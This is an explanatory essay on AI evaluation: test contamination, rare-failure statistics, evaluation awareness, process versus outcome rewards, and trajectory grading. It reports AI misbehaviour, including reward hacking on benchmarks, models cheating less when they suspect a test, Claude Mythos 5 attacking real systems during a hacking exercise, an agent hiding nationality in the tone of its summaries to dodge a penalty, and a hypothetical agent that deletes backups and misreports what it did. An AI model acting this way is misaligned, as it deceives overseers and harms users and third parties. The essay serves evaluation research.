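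Another kind of training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This took about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near-copies and produced the same improvement on the test, but better results in the audits. Two models could therefore have the same low rate of misbehaviour on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the audits cover a limited range of situations, so the results can't show that the better method works everywhere.

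Stockfish's developers face a milder version of this problem when they select patches with one opening book. In the earlier example, most of a patch's gain carried over to other openings, whereas training on the near-copies removed most of the misbehaviour on Anthropic's test without reducing it in the audits. One likely reason is that Fishtest only filters patches that people wrote to make the engine stronger in general, while training adjusts the model to fit the examples. Giving an engine a list of the best replies to every position in the test book would be a closer parallel.

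The comparison also fails because chess has a clear standard outside the test. Developers who suspect that a patch's result depends on the opening book can play more games from other openings and measure the difference in Elo. Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a model might deceive or harm someone, so a second set of dilemmas may have the same gaps as the first. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which Stockfish cannot do.

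The consequences also differ. An engine that does worse outside its opening book loses only a few half-points. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test makes misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) harder to detect but does not substantially reduce it. Their test was useful because it revealed a wider fault, and the training mostly removed that sign of it.

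### How other results exposed these failures

Much of the evidence against these statistics comes from other statistics. The audits found problems that Anthropic's dilemmas no longer detected, and the hidden tests in *SpecBench* found failures that the visible tests had missed. Reading the code would have been a poor substitute for the hidden tests, because agents now write programs too long for a developer to review properly. Outcome-based evaluation worked in both cases once the researchers used a measure that the model had not been trained on or the agent had not optimized for.

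Suspicious results can also help people choose which runs to read. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the organisation found cheating by OpenAI's model o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks. METR looked for unusually high scores, inspected those runs by hand, and found cheating in three groups of tasks. It then examined every run in those groups and found far more. Many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores, which means the scores alone would have badly understated how often the model tried.

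METR could not use high scores to spot possible cheating on HCAST, another set of tasks, because many runs were marked only pass or fail and no score could exceed 1. It had another model look for suspected cheating instead. Checking high scores and using a model both raised many false alarms.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study in which Cursor used a model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the projects' later history from the test environment and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

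If 63% of the successes relied on a known fix, those successes made up about 55% of all the tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points under the stricter setup. Provided that the stricter setup changed nothing else, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Reading the attempts showed how often the model had taken the shortcut, but it took the new test to show how much the model had depended on it. With the shortcut closed, the pass rate again measured something close to coding ability.

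Better measures are also becoming easier to build. OpenAI notes that flaws in benchmarks have recently become easier to detect because more capable models can help find them. But developers still have to decide what to measure. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it already had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not included their work in its release checks. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, were already counting mates when Chaly's patch made the engine worse at finding them.

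## How many clean trials show that a dangerous failure is rare?

A test can measure the right thing and still miss a rare failure. If an AI model deletes a user's files once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who checks 3,000 tasks has a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A clean record therefore puts only a rough upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

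Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

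p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 clean trials can rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 1 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if people use the model 100 million times a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials. To show that there is less than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million.

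A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Developers normally repair a fault when they find it, but then the earlier trials were of a system that no longer exists. Strictly, they should restart the count of trials from zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common target for an aircraft's flight controls is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the controls meet this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

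Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates. They also rejected a popular workaround, having separate teams write several versions of a program. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But programs built separately can share a weakness, as several Go programs did, and confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

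Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure,

chance of another s hours without a failure = t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion.

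The best-known example is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

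Even then, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a death, while cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same comparison. Testers can often measure a milder failure instead, but they then have to assume the serious failure becomes rarer too.

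### Why chess never needed this proof

Stockfish's developers need to know whether its average score rises, not whether any particular blunder is rare. Stockfish can lose at most one point per game, so a fault too rare to appear in 100,000 games hardly affects that average.

The loss from an AI model's failure has no such cap. Suppose a model's help is worth $1 per task, but a certain failure costs $1 million. A failure rate of one in a million would cancel the benefit, and it takes 3 million clean trials to rule that rate out. After 3,000 clean trials, the average loss could still be as high as $1,000 per task.

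### Trials that don't resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the developer never thought to test, and the model fails on one in 100 of those requests. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and no number of further trials on the kinds already tested will reveal it.

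Repeating the same few tests has a similar effect. A developer who runs 100 prompts 30 times each has 3,000 results, but if failures depend mostly on the prompt, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Testers also have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, a record that looks clean gives a limit of 6/n.

A model's failure rate can depend heavily on the conditions. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected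 real people and organisations.

Anthropic also searched its own records for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The two investigations counted slightly different things, but the rates are too far apart for that to explain:

| Records examined | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
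| Anthropic's hacking tests with possible internet access | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many tests unrelated to hacking | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last figure would be a poor guide to the risk of giving a model a hacking task and an internet connection, because most of the 481 million records probably came from situations in which the model had no reason or no means to break into anything.

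### When a model suspects a test

A language model may recognise a test and act differently, which aircraft software does not do. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

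Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 trials give evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation, by the rule of three, rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 120 without saying so, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 sometimes did.

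That is a worst case, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate considering a test from acting on it. Investigators reviewed recorded audits of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audits, they found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that this doesn't show whether the choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much.

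In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a test Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of almost five.

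Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that accompany awareness of a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's report on the model's tests), doing this made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on its rates of deception and power-seeking. Its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier Claude models with unaltered signals.

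Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that a model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which would inflate its score.

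Evaluators therefore can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI could not agree on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The cause might be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Their own case supports this, because the people in the original incident were real.

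### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. A tester can instead look for the situations most likely to cause them, as researchers did when they trained programs to beat KataGo. A single failure found this way proves that the system can fail, however many ordinary trials it has passed.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the rule of three doesn't apply to situations that someone picked for being difficult. The tester may have lacked skill or time. A search that finds failures doesn't give a failure rate either, unless the tester knows how much more often the search produces difficult situations than ordinary use does. Suppose it produces them 10,000 times as often, and the model fails in 20 of 1,000 attempts. If the model fails only in difficult situations, its failure rate in ordinary use is 2% divided by 10,000, or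 two in a million.

This correction is called importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that it worked better than random trials on small models, but Wu and Hilton had defined the mix of inputs themselves, and nobody has an exact description of what millions of users will ask.

Testers can also search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's first scan, of 141,000 records, missed some tests in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while collecting records for METR and found a fourth incident. They then widened the search to 481 million records, filtered them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This method can find a break-in only after it has happened, so it can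 shorten a series of failures but can't prevent the first.

### Extrapolating from near failures

A model that answers a question safely once might still give a harmful answer to the same question once in every 1,000 attempts. An ordinary test, which asks the question once, would probably record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened.

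The researchers estimated the chance that each question in a test set would produce a harmful answer. In most of the experiments, they could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly, without asking each question thousands of times, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of questions.

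In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln(p) by the same factor, where p is the probability of failure for the worst question. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a −ln(p) of 10, and the worst of 1,000 has a −ln(p) of 7. The factor is 0.7, which gives:

| Number of questions | −ln(p) | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
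| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1 in 130 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 31 |

The last two rows are forecasts. A developer who asked each of 1,000 test questions once would probably see no failures, but the test would still contain enough information to warn the developer about a release that will face 100,000 questions.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten most failure-prone questions out of 100, 500 or 1,000, then used it to predict how failure-prone the worst question would be among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve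 to all the questions.

A factor of ten is a large error, but the rule of three gives only a limit, not an estimate. However, the forecast depends on only ten questions, and it can fail if the most dangerous kind of question is too rare to be among them. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions come from the same source as later ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption, and so does a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

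### Using knowledge of how the system works

Developers know things about a system besides its test results, and this can make a short clean record more convincing. Suppose they estimate from a model's training that it has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would cause a failure in one use in 1,000. A model with the fault would pass all of 3,000 trials only 5% of the time, so a clean record lowers the chance of the fault from 1% to about 0.05%.

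Most of that confidence comes from the original 1% chance of the fault, which the trials did not establish. The trials also help much less if the model hides the fault whenever it suspects a test. If it hid the fault in 96% of the trials, the chance of the fault would fall only from 1% to 0.9%.

Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of evidence for ordinary software, including the quality of the development process and mathematical proofs about the program. They doubted that it could support claims of failure rates anywhere near one in a billion hours. Language models are harder to assess this way because their behaviour comes from training, and nobody can yet check it line by line against a specification.

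Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) nevertheless relies on such a combined argument. It combines test results with the company's experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how the current ones were trained, and experiments in which the company deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour. It also relies on safeguards to prevent some of the harm if a model misbehaves. One limitation it lists is that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than Anthropic believes.

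Experience with earlier models is useful only if developers know how those models behaved. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty following the hacking incidents, one of which happened in January but went unnoticed until August.

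## Does rewarding sound steps work better than rewarding right answers?

Developers can judge results or steps in training as well as in testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, from a process reward, which adds up scores for the steps. A faulty reward misleads developers, as a faulty test does, and also changes the model.

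### One problem, two rewards

A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 15 of them. How many are left? The right answer is 48 − 15, or 33. Suppose a model writes:

- 4 × 12 = 46
- 46 − 15 = 33

Both lines are wrong, since 4 × 12 is 48 and 46 − 15 is 31, but the errors cancel out. An outcome-based grader compares the final answer, 33, with the answer key and gives the full reward of 1. Training then makes both wrong lines slightly more likely. A process-based grader checks each line and gives no credit for either.

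Suppose another attempt correctly reaches 48 but then subtracts incorrectly and ends with 32. The outcome-based grader gives it 0, so training discourages the correct multiplication along with the bad subtraction. The process-based grader rewards the multiplication and identifies the subtraction as the error.

Real models also reach right answers by unsound steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a deliberately bad example. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer of 12.

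Nobody can read the millions of attempts that training produces, so a process-based grader is usually another language model, trained on labelled steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that human experts give good labels but are slow and expensive. A cheaper method has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 2 of 20 continuations from "4 × 12 = 46" reach the right answer, 33, that step scores 0.1. This method scores a step by its results, so a wrong step can score well if the model often makes a second error that cancels it.

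### The case for supervising process

Bad reasoning in a word problem does little harm, but a system that acts in the world could learn to get good results by harmful means. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, make this argument in their essay *The spectrum* (2022), which other researchers cite as *Supervise process, not outcomes*.

Developers want to reward a system for avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Nobody can measure that, so they reward a stand-in such as profit or user ratings, and training favours whatever raises it. Doing the job well may be a weak system's best way to raise the stand-in, but a more capable system might find it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution. If a supervisor instead rewards each step only after understanding why it is good, the system gains nothing from a step whose only merit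 is a better final score.

The developer of a program that advises a business could train it on the profits that follow its decisions, or reward recommendations that a human manager approves beforehand, after examining them with other AI tools. If misleading regulators would raise profits, training on profits would reward that plan as long as nobody found out, whereas training on approval would reward it only if the manager didn't notice the deception or didn't mind it.

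Stuhlmüller and Byun also point to tasks whose results arrive too late to be useful, such as predicting a policy's effects over several decades. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They could not launch thousands of telescopes and count the successes, the way Stockfish's developers run thousands of games and count the results.

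The essay concedes that outcome-based training tends to work better. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced systems built by hand from understandable parts, and performed much better.

### Can people judge the steps?

The safety argument assumes that a supervisor can tell good steps from bad ones. People often disagree about which steps are good, even in school mathematics, where judging them should be easy. Uesato and colleagues gave raters a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. For the model whose solutions they disagreed about most, the raters disagreed about nearly a quarter of the solutions with right answers. At least one rater found a mistake in 31.7% of these solutions, and both did in 7.9%.

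For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues screened the people who labelled steps. Each candidate had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time.

Judging a system's steps takes more expertise in harder subjects. Anyone with the right instruments can measure how much power a computer chip uses, but judging each decision in its design takes a specialist. When the system is better than any specialist, as Stockfish is at chess, the person judging its steps may reject the best ones.

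Other steps are easier to judge than the final answer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Two leading models still rated its answer 0.85 or higher out of 1, though a simple program could detect the missing retrieval from the agent's record. *FaithMed* (2026) makes medical reasoning easier to judge by comparing steps taken with similar evidence available. A grader scores each step against a list of criteria, and training rewards the steps that score better than the others in the comparison.

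### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language, using GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. To reward right answers, they had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. To teach sound steps, they trained the same original model to imitate solutions written by people.

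In the tests, each trained model wrote 96 solutions to a problem. The researchers chose one from those with the most common answer, or used a trained grader to choose. They counted wrong final answers, then had people look for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each model:

| What the model learned from | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
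|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome-based grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-based grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-based grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome-based grader's scores | Outcome-based grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The models in the first two rows made almost the same number of errors in their final answers, but the one trained on right answers reasoned badly more often. With 200 solutions per model, that gap of 8.4 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the raters' disagreements add to the uncertainty. Training on answers required much less human labelling, at most four tokens (words or parts of words) per question compared with hundreds for a full solution.

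The outcome-based grader did surprisingly well at reducing bad reasoning. Although it was trained only on whether final answers were right, its scores for individual steps agreed with people's judgements 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the grader found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers. By contrast, manipulating a user may raise the user's satisfaction rating.

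Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more human labels. They left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and compared only graders. For each problem, the model wrote many solutions, each grader picked the one it rated highest, and the researchers checked whether the final answer was right.

The process-based grader learned from about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. For most of these solutions, people stopped labeling at the first mistake. The grader estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these estimates to score the solution. Ten steps estimated at 98% each give a score of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If one of those estimates is 10% instead, the score falls to about 8%.

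With this grader, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The researchers also tested the graders on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in training. The process-based grader picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-based grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

These two graders had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained graders on the same solutions, using their best process-based grader in place of human labellers. Learning from steps still worked better at every amount of data. They think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because that study had collected too few step labels.

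Lightman and colleagues concluded that process-based grading was both safer and more effective, so developers would not have to give up performance to use it. They measured effectiveness by whether final answers were correct, which is an outcome-based test. But they used the grader only to choose among finished solutions. When a grader supplies the rewards for training, the model shifts towards whatever the grader overrates, so small errors in the grader can matter much more.

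### What changed with DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic, mainly by rewarding right answers. A program compared each final answer with the answer key or ran tests on the model's code. R1-Zero also received a reward for laying out its response in the required format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

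The model made 16 attempts at each question, and DeepSeek calculated how much better each was than the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the baker's problem reach 33, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The solution with two cancelling errors gets the same +1.73 as the sound ones. This probably does little harm overall, because errors seldom cancel and sound steps appear much more often in solutions with right answers. Stockfish's method of tuning many constants at once relies on the same kind of averaging.

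On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions became longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training a model to imitate worked solutions because it suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. But the web pages and e-books used in the model's earlier training contained a lot of written reasoning.

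DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and reports three difficulties. A single step in general reasoning was hard to define. It was also hard to tell whether a step was right, because automatic labels could be poor and people could not label enough steps. When a trained grader supplied the rewards, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader took more computing power. DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts and says its failure does not prove that the approach can't work. It did find process-based graders good at ranking finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had.

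Because DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unsupervised, it was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the model's successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

R1-Zero's success also depended on answers that a program could check. To train R1 on general requests, DeepSeek used trained graders for helpfulness and safety, and the safety grader read the reasoning as well as the final response. DeepSeek limited this training to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because it found that more could lead to reward hacking. R1 is therefore strong evidence for outcome rewards in mathematics and programming, but weak evidence against Stuhlmüller and Byun, who were most concerned with tasks where good results are hard to measure.

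### Combining the two rewards

More recent work often combines process and outcome rewards. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites studies in which process-based graders improved mathematical reasoning more than outcome-based ones, but notes that process-based graders are harder to build. *VeriGate* (2026) takes it as settled that process rewards are useful and focuses on how to add them without losing the reliability of checking final answers.

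*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares process rewards, outcome rewards and three mixtures of them in small language models. The process reward is the share of steps that are correct. The two flawed solutions to the baker's problem show how much the weights matter:

| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Reward for two cancelling errors | Reward for one right step and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
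| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Once the answer has more than a third of the weight, the solution with no correct steps earns the higher reward. If most of the weight is on the steps, a model can earn rewards for fluent reasoning that never reaches the answer.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by comparing wrong solutions only with one another. Suppose three wrong solutions to a problem have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Subtracting their average leaves bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Training still favours the best-reasoned of the three, but wrong solutions gain nothing as a group, so the reward still depends mainly on the final answer.

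For tasks with a reliable answer key, outcome rewards are the better main training signal. R1-Zero's improvement is the strongest evidence for this, and DeepSeek's attempt to use process rewards at the same scale brought little benefit for the resources it used. Process-based graders are more useful for choosing among finished solutions, and perhaps for adding detail to an outcome reward.

### An agent that looks one step ahead

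Rewarding every step does not by itself stop a system from learning a harmful plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so it can favour an early step that only helps the system exploit a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to remove this incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary training favours the action with the highest value of

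reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The agent can still learn a plan with many steps, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful. A step that only makes sense as part of a plan the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise a harmful plan.

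One test used invented loan applications. An agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

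With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $355 a year more than she spent. The summary described her finances favourably when the application called her Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English".

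The MONA agent did not learn to do this. Changing the nationalities in the applications barely affected its results but greatly reduced the other agent's score. The drawback of MONA was a lower measured score, roughly the best possible without knowing the nationality. A rule based on cash flow alone would be right 70% of the time, so avoiding the forbidden information could lower accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

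The penalty seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid nationality. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it before training. The hidden signal therefore probably came from the reward for correct decisions, not from trying to avoid the penalty.

In another experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that the researchers had kept back.

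MONA's benefit disappears if the approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers had an unchanging copy of the model make the decision and rewarded each summary according to how that decision turned out. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the tone affected the copy's decisions. Labelling steps by how often they lead to right answers has the same weakness. It can help a model solve mathematics problems, but it does not provide the protection that Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted from supervising process.

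MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. An agent could still write a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them, or flatter a user in a single reply. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful a step is. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and a bad one does little damage.

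This protection may also keep the agent from ever learning good strategies that people don't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

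Winning is a perfect measure of success in Go, so AlphaGo's developers could safely reward a winning move that nobody understood. When a measure might be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be a brilliant discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

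## What does reading an agent's record reveal, and can the record be trusted?

A chess engine's record contains only its moves and the numbers behind them, but an AI agent's record also includes the reasons it writes down as it works. Those reasons can reveal faults that aren't visible in a good result, but they can also mislead, because the model may leave out what influenced it.

### What a trajectory contains

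An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its messages, its tool calls and their results. It often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts or answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a full server without touching the backups. The run might go like this:

- The agent lists the largest folders and finds 15 GB of old logs and 30 GB of backups.
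- It reasons that deleting the logs would not free enough space and that the backups look out of date.
- It deletes the backups, which frees 30 GB.
- It tells the user that it has made room by removing old files.

A developer could grade this run with a script that inspects the server afterwards. The agent passes if the script checks only the free space and fails if it also checks that the backups still exist, but somebody has to think of that second check beforehand. A second language model, known as a judge, could read the whole trajectory and flag the deletion even if nobody had foreseen it. A person could do the same, but some runs now contain about 2,000 actions, which is a lot to read.

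A script that checks the server afterwards can't detect some faults. If the agent had read a colleague's private messages while looking for large files, the server would look the same as if it hadn't.

When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Mythos 5, it found a real case in which the model ignored an instruction. The model recognised that force-quitting and reopening a program broke its instructions, but reasoned that the grader would look only at a file's final state. A classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes because the model had argued its way around a constraint. In 42% of those episodes, its excuse was that the tests would not check.

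### When a script and a judge disagree

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, used both a script and a judge to grade agents on 356 tasks that gave them opportunities to do harm. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models complied. After each run, a script checked the final state for specific harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document, and the model GPT-4.1 judged the trajectory. The results for five of the seven models were:

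| Model | Judge found unsafe behaviour | Script found harm | Script found harm but judge called the run safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% |

The first two columns of figures leave out runs in which the agent failed before it reached the dangerous part of the task. The last column, the study's disagreement rate, leaves out the many runs that the judge flagged and the script did not. For GPT-4o, these made up at least 33% of the runs, the difference between the judge's rate and the script's. The judge could flag a failed attempt or an offensive message, which the scripts could not detect.

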